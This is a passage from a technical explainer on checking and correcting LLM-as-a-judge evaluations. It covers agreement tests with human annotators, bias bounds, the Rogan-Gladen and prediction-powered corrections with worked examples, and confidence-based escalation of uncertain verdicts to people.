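An increase means that the judge agreed with people more than they agreed with each other, which happened in most cases where a judge passed. All 11 text judges passed on the restaurant reviews, including models small enough to run on a laptop, and none passed on persuasiveness. One pair in each mixed panel still consists of two people, so an alpha of 0.06 suggests that Gemini agreed with people about persuasiveness no better than chance. The task mattered more than the choice of judge, so a good result on one task is not a good reason to skip the check on another.

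The test is unreliable when people barely agree, because the margin grows with their disagreement. A judge that answers at random starts to pass once human alpha falls below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That rules out some of the work testers most want to automate, such as choosing between machine-made images, videos or speech clips, where human alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.12.

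A judge can also pass the test overall but agree poorly with some groups of people. On the conversations about safety, four judges passed with their best prompts when the test pooled all annotators. When the test was run separately for 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four, Gemma 3 12B, passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx annotators. No test of this type can detect mistakes that the judge and the people share.

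### Items with more than one defensible verdict

Both tests assume that a label fully captures an annotator's opinion. As explained in the previous section, annotators who find either verdict reasonable still have to choose one, and this can distort the choice between two judges.

Suppose two judges grade the same 100 answers, 30 of which could reasonably pass or fail, and people happen to pass all 30. A strict judge gets 68 of the 70 clear answers right and fails 20 of the ambiguous ones. A lenient judge gets only 60 of the clear answers right but passes all the ambiguous ones. The lenient judge agrees with people on 90% of the answers, and the strict judge on 78%. If any reasonable verdict counts as correct, the strict judge scores 98% and the lenient judge 90%.

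Guerdan and colleagues found a similar reversal among judges of toxic comments. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored best on the usual agreement measure. They then assumed that 30% of the people who had chosen "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Under that assumption, Claude's decisions about which comments to suppress matched people's on 55% of items, compared with 84% for Mistral Small. They had to assume a figure because the dataset records only one choice per person, and at 20% or less Claude was still the best judge. The final version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), provides firmer evidence than the toxicity test alone because it covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It reports that standard validation can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse.

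Adding a "maybe" option for answers that could go either way is an easy remedy. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option was as good for selecting judges as three ratings per item without it. When raters had to pick a single verdict, going from one rating to three helped more than changing the agreement measure. A single rating is a noisy measure of a group's opinion, and in the simulations it led to a different decision from the whole group's on 30% of items. Raters' careless mistakes had less effect on which judge ranked highest, since they lowered every judge's agreement in much the same way.

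### How far a score can be wrong at 90% agreement

Even if the human labels are sound, a high agreement rate leaves a lot of room for error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write judge bias as

judge bias = (1 − specificity) × (1 − b) − (1 − sensitivity) × b

where b is the share of the model's answers that are truly good. The first term is the share of all answers that are bad but pass, and the second is the share that are good but fail. In the opening example they are 12% and 2%, which gives the bias of 10 points.

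The agreement rate, r, fixes only the sum of the two terms, which is 1 − r. If all the mistakes are of one kind, the score is off by the full 1 − r, in either direction. At 90% agreement, a model that deserves 70% could score 80%, while a model that deserves 85% could score 75%. Without further assumptions, the judge is certain to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 20 points at 90% agreement. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and separating those would take an agreement rate above 99% for every model. Confirming such a rate would also take many labels. A tester who labels 300 items and finds no disagreement can say with 95% confidence only that agreement is at least 99%, and would need another 300 labels for the next model.

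This is a worst case, and real judges usually do better. In LongDS-Bench, the data analysis benchmark from the first section, the judge agreed with people on 93% of answers, which allows a bias of up to 7 points. The actual bias was about 3 points because the judge's mistakes partly cancelled out.

Rankings are also safer if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for every model. The judge from the opening example would then give 60% to a model that deserves 50%, 82% to one that deserves 80%, and 89% to one that deserves 90%. The scores are wrong and the gaps are too small, but the order is right. This can hold even for a very poor judge. Dorner and colleagues simulated one that gave the correct answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, and it preserved the ranking almost perfectly.

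High agreement between the judge and people is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a correct ranking. The ranking is at risk when the judge's mistakes depend on which model it is scoring, such as when it favours its own model family or a particular style. Pooling answers from several models in one calibration set can hide this, so it is safer to calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.

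### Judges that are weaker than the models they rank

A judge's scoring errors vary between models, and this is especially damaging when the judge is less accurate than the models it scores. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and its answers serve as the answer key. One model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 right plus 10 more. The first model's true accuracy is 85%, but it scores 95% and beats the second, which scores its true 90%, because a model loses a mark whenever it correctly answers a question the judge got wrong. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses completely whenever the questions have two possible answers and every model correctly answers all the questions the judge does.

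They illustrate the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with models that are now old. GPT-4, with 84% accuracy, judged Claude Sonnet and a series of invented models made by correcting more and more of Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic case, Llama 3 70B, with 79% accuracy, judged the ten models that led a public MMLU ranking in July 2024. Its answers changed their order substantially but didn't fully reverse it.

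Newer judges would make fewer mistakes on MMLU, but the models they rank have also improved, and the argument depends on the difference between the two. It applies less well when judging is easier than answering. A judge with an expert's rubric may only need to check whether a deadline appears in the text, which it can do without knowing the benefits system. The result is most worrying when the judge has to work out the right answer itself, as with a difficult proof or diagnosis without a reference answer. The same paper proves that, under similar conditions, a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for an accurate score.

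Dorner and colleagues also suggest replacing the agreement rate with the average of sensitivity and specificity. The judge that passes everything then scores 50%, the same as guessing, although its agreement rate was 90%. But a high average still doesn't guarantee that a judge makes mistakes equally often for every model.

### Choosing which items people label

Because labels are expensive, testers want to use as few as possible to measure a judge's reliability. In the experiments with recent judges, those that passed the replacement test with 300 items typically needed only about 110 to pass. That is still over 300 labels, because each item needs at least three. A hundred items also give only a rough agreement rate. If the judge agrees with people on 90 of 100, the margin of error is about plus or minus 6 percentage points.

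It can help to choose carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models as inexpensive substitutes for people. These models score every item, so the tester can calculate how closely the judge agrees with them across the whole collection. A program then draws 20 random subsets of the size the tester can afford to have labelled, and keeps the one where the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to that overall figure. People label only this subset. A subset where the judge's agreement with the other models is unusually high or low would probably also misrepresent its agreement with people.

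The team tried this on 15 datasets with four measures of agreement between scores. On average, it estimated the judge's reliability 18.7% more accurately than a random subset of the same size, or equally accurately with 32.5% fewer labels. This saved $1,041.67 on one set of medical texts that needed expert annotators. The gain was smaller when the goal was only to determine whether the judge's reliability was above a set threshold. An earlier paper from the same group, *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges* (Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, 2025), compared seven ways of choosing items and reported estimates up to 41% more precise than with random sampling. It also gave a formula for how many labels are enough.

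The method assumes that the judge disagrees with other models on roughly the same answers where it disagrees with people. If all the models share a weakness, such as overlooking missing deadlines, they will agree with each other on the affected answers, and the selected subset may contain too many or too few of them. Unlike random sampling, the method also doesn't guarantee that the estimate is right on average. A team deciding whether to develop a judge further may accept that in exchange for a smaller typical error. A team that also wants to use the labels to correct a published score should use a random sample, because the usual correction formulas assume one.

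## Correcting automated scores with a few human labels

Once testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct its average score without changing any of its verdicts. This gives a better estimate of the pass rate but doesn't identify which of the 6,000 passed answers should have failed. The method also treats the human labels as correct, so any mistakes that people and the judge share remain in the estimate.

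Testers mainly use two methods, which can give the same corrected score with very different margins of error. To compare them, take a somewhat weaker judge than the one in the previous section. It also passes 6,000 of the 10,000 answers, and people again pass 150 of the 300 they label, but its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 70%.

| | People say good | People say bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
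| Judge passes | 135 | 45 | 180 |
| Judge fails | 15 | 105 | 120 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

A tester who ignored the judge would report 150 ÷ 300, or 50%, with a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300), or ±5.7 percentage points. A correction that uses the judge is worthwhile only if its margin of error is smaller.

### The Rogan-Gladen formula

Epidemiologists have a similar problem with screening tests, which miss some sick people and flag some healthy ones. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The judge's pass rate consists of the good answers it rightly passes and the bad ones it wrongly passes:

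pass rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (pass rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, that is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or 50%.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. Here it is 0.6, so a 10-point rise in the true rate raises the judge's pass rate by only 6 points. The judge therefore overrates models whose true rate is below 75% and underrates those whose true rate is higher.

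The margin of error has to allow for three uncertain quantities: the judge's pass rate, its specificity and its sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

variance = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − t)² × q₀(1 − q₀) ÷ m₀ + t² × q₁(1 − q₁) ÷ m₁] ÷ J²

where p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, t is the corrected rate, q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ bad answers, and q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ good answers. In the example, the three terms in the brackets are

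- 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000024
- 0.5² × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 150 = 0.00035
- 0.5² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 150 = 0.00015

They add up to 0.000524, and dividing by 0.6² gives 0.00146. The square root is 0.038, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 7.5 points. (Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which makes it 7.6.) Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 300 labels, so judging another 10,000 answers would barely help.

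In simulations with a similar judge, 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels, the interval around the corrected pass rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected pass rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancelled out.

### Why the judge can make the estimate worse

The 7.5-point margin is wider than the 5.7 points from the human labels alone, so this tester would have done better to ignore the judge. The formula uses the labels only to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity. It does not directly use the human pass rate of 150 out of 300 randomly chosen answers, which is a decent estimate on its own. It then divides by 0.6, which magnifies every error in the other figures.

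Lee and colleagues calculate how accurate a judge must be for the formula to beat human labels alone, assuming the judge can score an unlimited number of answers. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 85%, and at that level the formula helps only for a model whose true score is 50%. With both at 90%, it helps for models with true scores between 17% and 83%. A leading model's true score may well be above that range.

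They checked seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers, and none qualified, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini qualified, so here too a judge's suitability depends on the task. The judge from the previous section, with 96% sensitivity and 76% specificity, would narrowly qualify, by 5.4 points.

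### Prediction-powered inference

The second method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the judge's average and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores on the labelled answers:

corrected rate = judge's average on the unlabelled answers + average of (human − judge) on the labelled answers

People passed 15 answers that the judge failed (+1 each) and failed 45 that it passed (−1 each). The average difference is −30 ÷ 300, or −10 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 60% − 10% = 50%. The same correction works for scores from 1 to 10, where sensitivity and specificity aren't defined.

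The margin is smaller because the differences vary less than the labels do. The variance of a pass-or-fail label is 0.25 when half the answers are good. The differences are 0 on 240 of the 300 items, and their variance is 60 ÷ 300 − 0.1² = 0.19. Adding the uncertainty in the judge's average on the other 9,700 answers gives a total variance of 0.19 ÷ 300 + 0.24 ÷ 9,700 = 0.00066, which corresponds to a margin of 5.0 points.

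With a poor enough judge, though, the differences vary more than the labels, and this method too does worse than ignoring the judge. A weighted version avoids the problem:

corrected rate = human average + w × (judge's average on the unlabelled answers − judge's average on the labelled answers)

The 300 labelled answers may, by luck, be a little better than the rest. If so, the judge will probably pass a larger share of them than of the others, and the formula then lowers the human average to compensate. Setting w to 0 removes the judge's effect, and setting it to 1 gives the unweighted formula.

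Dorner and colleagues give the weight that minimises the variance:

w = covariance of human and judge scores ÷ [(1 + n ÷ N) × variance of judge scores]

Here n is the number of labelled answers and N is the number of unlabelled ones. Of the 300 answers, 135 (45%) pass with both people and the judge. If their verdicts were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of answers would pass with both. The covariance is the difference, 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The variance of the judge's scores is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so w = 0.15 ÷ (1.031 × 0.24), or about 0.61.

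The variance of the corrected rate is then the variance from human labels alone minus the judge's contribution:

0.25 ÷ 300 − (0.15² ÷ 0.24) ÷ (300 × 1.031) = 0.00083 − 0.00030 = 0.00053

This gives a margin of 4.5 points. The gain can be expressed as an effective sample size, which *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) defines as the number of human labels that would give an equally narrow interval on their own. In the example it is 0.25 ÷ 0.00053, or about 470, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts narrow the interval as much as about 170 extra human labels would.

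The same calculations for the better judge from the previous section give smaller margins throughout:

| Method | Judge with 90% sensitivity, 70% specificity | Judge with 96% sensitivity, 76% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±5.7 points | ±5.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±7.5 | ±5.4 |
| Prediction-powered, unweighted | ±5.0 | ±4.2 |
| Prediction-powered, weighted | ±4.5 | ±3.9 |

Proofs by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, explain the order of the last three rows. They show that, in large samples, Rogan-Gladen has a larger variance than even unweighted prediction-powered inference unless the judge is perfect. They also show that for pass-or-fail scores no other method of this general type can beat the weighted version. The proofs assume that the labelled answers are a random sample of the answers under evaluation.

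Another test of the methods used Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Only 10% of the votes, about 40 to 50 per pair of models, served as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide with the weighted method and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which is most of the range from 0% to 100%.

The judges seem to have added nothing in this comparison, because 40 to 50 human labels alone would give an interval about 24 to 26 points wide by the standard formula. Youden's J for these judges was only 0.14 to 0.46. With many human labels, the weighted method can't do worse than using the labels alone, but with a few dozen, the weight is itself a rough estimate. The usual interval formula is also less accurate with few labels. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* recommends bootstrap intervals in that case, which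 testers calculate by repeatedly resampling the data.

### Labels collected on a different model

Testers often label a calibration set once and reuse it for later models, whose answers may be much better or worse. Rogan-Gladen's one advantage is that it suits this kind of reuse, and Lee and colleagues prefer it mainly for that reason.

Suppose the company reuses its 300 labels for a new model that deserves 80%. The judge, whose sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, passes 0.9 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 78% of the new answers. The corrections give

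- Rogan-Gladen: (0.78 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ 0.6 = 80%
- unweighted prediction-powered inference: 78% − 10% = 68%
- weighted prediction-powered inference: 50% + 0.61 × (78% − 60%) = 61%

Only Rogan-Gladen gives the right answer. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge bias measured on the old model, but that bias depends on the share of answers that are good. The weighted version does worst because it relies more on the human average, which also comes from the old model. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that held the true rate of the test answers at 50% and varied that of the calibration answers from 25% to 75%.

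Their condition is that the judge passes the same share of good answers in both sets, and the same share of bad ones. Only the mix of good and bad answers may change. This is plausible if the same judge scores two versions of one model with the same prompt, but less so if the new model writes longer answers or makes subtler mistakes. Suppose half of the new model's answers are good, but its bad answers are more convincing, so the judge catches only 60% of them instead of 70%. The judge would then pass 65% of all the new model's answers, and the old figures would correct this to 58%. Dividing by J turns a 5-point error in the judge's pass rate into an 8-point error in the result.

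Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go wrong. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on two subjects from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark whose answer key took the place of human labels. In biology, Gemma scored 4.8 points higher by the answer key. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The table gives the estimates of Gemma's lead.

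| Method | Gemma's lead in biology (true value +4.8) | Gemma's lead in maths (true value +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibration shared between the models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Weighted prediction-powered, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

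In both subjects, the shared correction produced an estimate further from the truth than the raw scores did, and its interval still excluded zero. A reader would have confidently concluded that the worse biology model was better. Prediction-powered inference did best, but in biology its interval also did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero before sharing calibration data. This check would have given a clear warning in biology but not in maths, where the interval for the difference included zero and the shared correction still produced a winner between two nearly equal models. The check also requires labels for every model, so sharing saves less labelling than intended.

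Prediction-powered inference doesn't make it safer to correct one model's score with human labels from another. Fiedler proves that the weighted formula can be unbiased with another model's labels only if w equals 1 ÷ J. In the example above, that weight gives 50% + (1 ÷ 0.6) × 18% = 80%, which is the same as the Rogan-Gladen answer and also depends on a stable judge.

For a published comparison, it is therefore safer to label a random sample of each model's own answers and use the weighted method. Rogan-Gladen makes more sense when new labels cannot be collected and there is evidence that the judge's error rates are stable. If the error rates vary with something observable, such as answer length, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting short and long answers separately and combining the results.

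### How many labels a judge can replace

The judge in the example made 300 labels worth 470. Even an unlimited supply of its verdicts would raise this only to 480. Dorner and colleagues show that the number of human labels can grow at most by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the human and judge scores across answers. In the example, ρ² is 0.15² ÷ (0.25 × 0.24) = 0.375, so the factor is 1.6. They prove that no unbiased method can do better with pass-or-fail scores and randomly chosen labels. The only ways to gain more are to find a better judge, get more informative verdicts from it or choose the labelled items differently.

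The main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. If the judge agrees with people on at least half the answers, but its agreement rate is no higher than the share of the model's answers that are good, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the factor is at most 2 however many answers the judge scores.

For example, suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 answers are good and 100 are bad, and the judge agrees with people on 90% of them. The judge then makes 100 mistakes. In the best case, it fails all 100 bad answers but also 100 good ones, so half of its fails are wrong, and it reduces the number of human labels a tester needs by a factor of 1.8. In the worst case, it reaches the same 90% by passing every answer. Its verdicts are then unrelated to the human ones, like those of the random judge in the previous section, and it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

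The limit of two applies to neither example judge in the table of margins, because each agrees with people far more often than the evaluated model's answers are good. The better judge makes 300 labels worth about 630. A judge becomes less useful as the model it scores improves, even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. If 90% of the model's answers were good, the weaker judge would agree with people on 88% of answers, so the limit would apply and 300 labels with that judge would be worth about 390.

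Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models from 2024 and earlier. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the factor was below 2, and often far below, in every case except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 judging chatbot answers, it came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. They also cite earlier work on prediction-powered evaluation in which the gain rarely exceeded 50% and never reached 100%.

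The limit has several exceptions. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling rises from 2 to 4. Such a judge may be realistic where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Asking the judge for a probability instead of a yes or no also helps a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities on MMLU, it slightly more than doubled the value of the labels for a model five points less accurate than itself, but less than doubled it for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling each one separately may also help, though in the experiments this rarely more than doubled the labels' value.

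Whether the limit applies to a newer judge depends on whether that judge is more reliable at judging than the model being tested is at the task. Testers can estimate this from their calibration set.

### An experiment with 5,000 judge labels

A test from August 2026 shows how little a weak judge can add. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) evaluated systems that look up documents before answering a question. One measure was how often a system behaved as it should, either by answering correctly after finding the right documents or by declining to answer when it hadn't found them. The test started with 200 fully labelled questions, then added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on others, using a statistical model that allowed for the judge's mistakes.

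| Judge verdicts added | Width of 95% interval, correct behaviour | Width of 95% interval, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.094 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.084 | 0.118 |
| 5,000 | 0.080 | 0.115 |

With 5,000 automated verdicts added, the 200 human labels gave intervals as narrow as about 275 labels would give alone for correct behaviour, and about 235 for correct answers. These equivalents follow from the width of an interval shrinking with the square root of the number of labels. Most of the narrowing came from the first 500 verdicts. The average error of the estimates hardly changed.

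The reason is the judge's low specificity. It accepted 88% to 94% of the correct answers, depending on the system, but also 32% to 43% of the wrong ones. Some of those "wrong" answers may have been right, because the labels came from exact matching against stored reference answers, which fails correct answers worded differently. With fairer labels, the judge might have looked more useful. The result also covers only one system on one dataset, with a small judge from 2024. Still, it is close to what the correlation formula predicts for a judge with those error rates, so there is little reason to think a better statistical method would have helped much.

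### When labels are very few or not random

With only a few dozen labels, the judge's estimated error rates can be far from the true ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restricts the error rates to a range that the labelled data make plausible. This can bias the estimate slightly, but it reduces random variation. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods, and up to about 30% lower when the method also split the answers by the judge's confidence and estimated each group separately.

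The gains were largest where labels were scarcest, which may suit a developer who wants the best estimate from a small budget. A method that accepts some bias is harder to defend for a published score, because the interval may be centred on the wrong value.

Labels also often come from a non-random sample. Arena-style leaderboards may collect more votes on new or closely ranked models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, extend prediction-powered inference to this case. They divide each vote's contribution by the probability that the site would choose that pair of models. A vote on a pair with a 10% chance of being chosen therefore counts five times as much as one on a pair with a 50% chance. This works only if the site knows those probabilities and never lets them fall too low.

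Human votes alone can leave rankings very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had a range of plausible ranks from 1 to 29. In Sargent and colleagues' synthetic experiments, adding a judge allowed the site to favour cheaper comparisons and cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision. They also prove that the site must keep collecting some human votes on randomly chosen pairs unless the judge is perfect, though a better judge reduces how many it needs.

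### Testing a failure rate against a safety limit

Sometimes whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit matters more than the exact rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of answers the judge fails. Suppose at most 10% of answers may be bad, and the judge fails 10% of good answers and 70% of bad ones. If exactly 10% of answers were bad, the judge would fail 0.1 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 16% of all answers. The model passes the test if the judge fails clearly fewer than 16%.

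How far below the limit a model must be to pass depends mostly on how well the tester knows the judge's error rates. If the tester knew them exactly and accepted a 5% risk of approving a model at the limit, a model would pass if the judge failed fewer than 15.4% of 10,000 answers. A model with a true failure rate of 9% could do so. If the tester estimates the error rates from 270 good and 30 bad labelled answers, the threshold falls to 12.9%, and a model would need a true failure rate of about 5% to pass. With 300 human labels and no judge, it could pass with an observed failure rate of about 7%. Feng and colleagues found the same kind of gap for every practical method they tested, and they derive the conditions under which testing with human labels alone is more likely to approve a safe model.

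Their test is also less likely to approve a safe model than a test based on prediction-powered inference. They accept this because their method shows testers what kinds of mistakes the judge makes, which helps in choosing a judge. But a tester can calculate sensitivity and specificity from the same labels and still use prediction-powered inference for the decision.

### Biases that judge verdicts alone can't reveal

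All these corrections need human labels or another trusted source of truth. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with ordinary pairwise comparisons, a judge's known biases can't be measured from its own verdicts alone. For instance, it is impossible to estimate from those verdicts how much the judge favours elaborate answers and then subtract that from the scores.

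Their proof uses a standard model in which each answer has a strength, and the judge's choice depends on the difference in strength between the two answers. Suppose an elaborate answer comes out 2 units stronger than a plain one. It may be 2 units better, or it may be no better and get a 2-unit bonus for its style. Both explanations predict the same verdicts against every other answer. More comparisons measure the 2-unit difference more precisely, but they don't show how much of it comes from quality and how much from style. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the data didn't favor any particular split between the two, even after the team increased the number of comparisons 26-fold.

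Statistical software will still produce a "debiased" score, but the result depends on the assumption that quality and style are unrelated. When elaborate answers really are better, the correction removes some of their real advantage. In tests where the team had made style independent of quality, the correction helped five cheap but reasonably competent judges find the best answers but did not help the leading models. It made results worse on SummEval, a set of news summaries, and on Nectar, a collection of chatbot answers.

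Position bias is different, because swapping two answers changes their order but not their quality. Xu and colleagues apply the same idea to style by presenting the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so they can separate the effect of style from that of quality. This works only when testers control how the answers are written. Testers comparing models that write their own answers can use a small set of answers of known quality to check whether the correction helps. With at least ten such answers, none of 6,000 trial decisions based on this check accepted a harmful correction.

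## Sending uncertain cases to people

Someone who uses verdicts one at a time, for example to decide which answers to show a customer, needs to know which verdicts to trust, and a corrected average doesn't help with that. The judge can give a confidence score with each verdict. Software then accepts the verdict if the score is above a threshold and otherwise sends the item to a person.

The main difficulty is choosing the threshold. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) introduces a method for this called selective evaluation. Testers first choose how often the accepted verdicts must agree with people, then use a calibration set to find a threshold that achieves that rate of agreement.

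### Setting the threshold

Suppose testers have 500 calibration items and want people to agree with at least 90% of the accepted verdicts. They start with a strict confidence threshold, such as 0.999, and count how many of the accepted verdicts people disagree with. They use that count to calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. If the limit is below 10%, they lower the threshold a little and repeat. Otherwise, they stop and use the last threshold that passed.

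The upper limit makes the test stricter when few items are above the threshold. For the threshold to pass, people can disagree with at most 14 of 200 accepted items (7%), or 1 of 50 (2%).

The method guarantees that

P(judge's verdict = human verdict | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here λ is the chosen threshold, α is the disagreement rate the testers will tolerate, and δ is the risk that an unlucky calibration set leads them to a threshold that is too low. Jung and colleagues set δ at 10%, so the target should be met for at least 90% of calibration sets.

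Testers go from strict to lenient because someone who tried a hundred thresholds and kept the most convenient one that passed would often keep one that had passed by luck. When testers stop at the first failure, a bad threshold can be accepted only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ.

The guarantee applies to the accepted verdicts on average, so verdicts just above the threshold may be right much less than 90% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration items resemble the items the judge will score later.

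### Estimating the judge's confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict. Another is the model's answer when asked how sure it is. Jung and colleagues found that both measures overstated how reliable the judges were. On one set of chat comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo's probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by an average of 22 percentage points.

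Their alternative, simulated annotators, imitates a panel of people. The tester prompts the judge several times, usually five, and each prompt includes a few example verdicts from a different human annotator. The confidence is

confidence = the larger of the two answers' average probabilities across the prompts

If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, the judge picks A with a confidence of 0.70, the mean of the five. Using the mean reduced the average gap from 22 points to about 10. It also ranked verdicts better. In 72% of comparisons, a verdict that people agreed with had a higher confidence than one they disagreed with, compared with 64% for the plain probability, 55% for the model's stated confidence and 50% for guessing.

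Imitating real people seems to explain little of the improvement. When the researchers replaced the annotators' example verdicts with random ones, the gap was still only 11 points. Most of the benefit probably comes from averaging over several prompts.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, measure a judge's confidence by averaging its probabilities over two prompts, one for each order of the answers. If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, the average is 0.6, so a verdict that depends on position gets low confidence. With Qwen2.5-14B as the judge on MT-Bench, confidence was higher for a right verdict than for a wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for simulated annotators. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the team's version of simulated annotators counted votes instead of averaging probabilities,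 which discards information. The method needs the model's probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

### How many items are left

Jung and colleagues combined selective evaluation with a cascade of three judges. Mistral-7B judged every item first. Items on which its confidence was too low went to GPT-3.5, and those on which GPT-3.5's confidence was also too low went to GPT-4 Turbo. Each judge had its own confidence threshold, set on the calibration items that the earlier judges had passed on. To keep the overall risk at 10%, they allotted a third of it to each threshold. If GPT-4 Turbo's confidence was also too low, the item stayed undecided.

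The judges are now obsolete, but the results show how quickly the number of undecided items grows as the target rises. The table applies the published coverage (the share of items the judges decided) to 10,000 items.

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Items left for people | Disagreements allowed among decided items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat comparisons | 80% | 79.1% | 2,090 | 1,582 |
| Chat comparisons | 85% | 63.2% | 3,680 | 948 |
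| Short summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 4,430 | 557 |
| Chat comparisons, calibrated on other models' answers | 90% | 31.8% | 6,820 | 318 |

On the summaries, the method met its target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, close to the guaranteed 90%. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever it gave them a probability of at least 0.9 covered far more items (89.6%) but met the target in only 42% of splits. Using GPT-4 alone with the observed disagreement rate, instead of its upper limit, covered 57.7% of items and met the target in 47.5% of splits. Using the upper limit therefore made the results much more reliable with little loss of coverage.

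The 80% target for chat is modest, because GPT-4 already agreed with people on about 78% of all the comparisons. The main gain was that the two cheaper models made 88% of the decisions. Whether this saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. At the 85% target, the cascade with five cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one, it cost about a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63.2% to 60.9%.

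If the tester wants an average score, someone has to judge the undecided answers too. Suppose 80% of the 5,570 decided answers are good, but only 50% of the 4,430 undecided ones are. Leaving out the undecided answers would give a score of 80%, when the true figure is about 67%.

Items that the judges leave undecided are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues asked three to five people about each of 600 chat comparisons. On average, 90% of them chose the majority verdict on items the judges had decided, compared with 82% on undecided items. One person's label is therefore less reliable on an escalated item than on a typical one, so a second reviewer may be worthwhile.

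### Later tests of the guarantee

When Jung and colleagues calibrated the original method on answers from some models and tested it on answers from others, it still met its targets in more than 90% of runs, though coverage at the 85% target fell to 55.4%.

A later test was less favourable. In *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran the method with two cascades of open models on four datasets, again with 500 calibration items. The guarantee was that the cascades would meet an 85% target in at least 90% of runs. With simulated annotators, they met it in 37% to 91% of runs, depending on the dataset and the judges.

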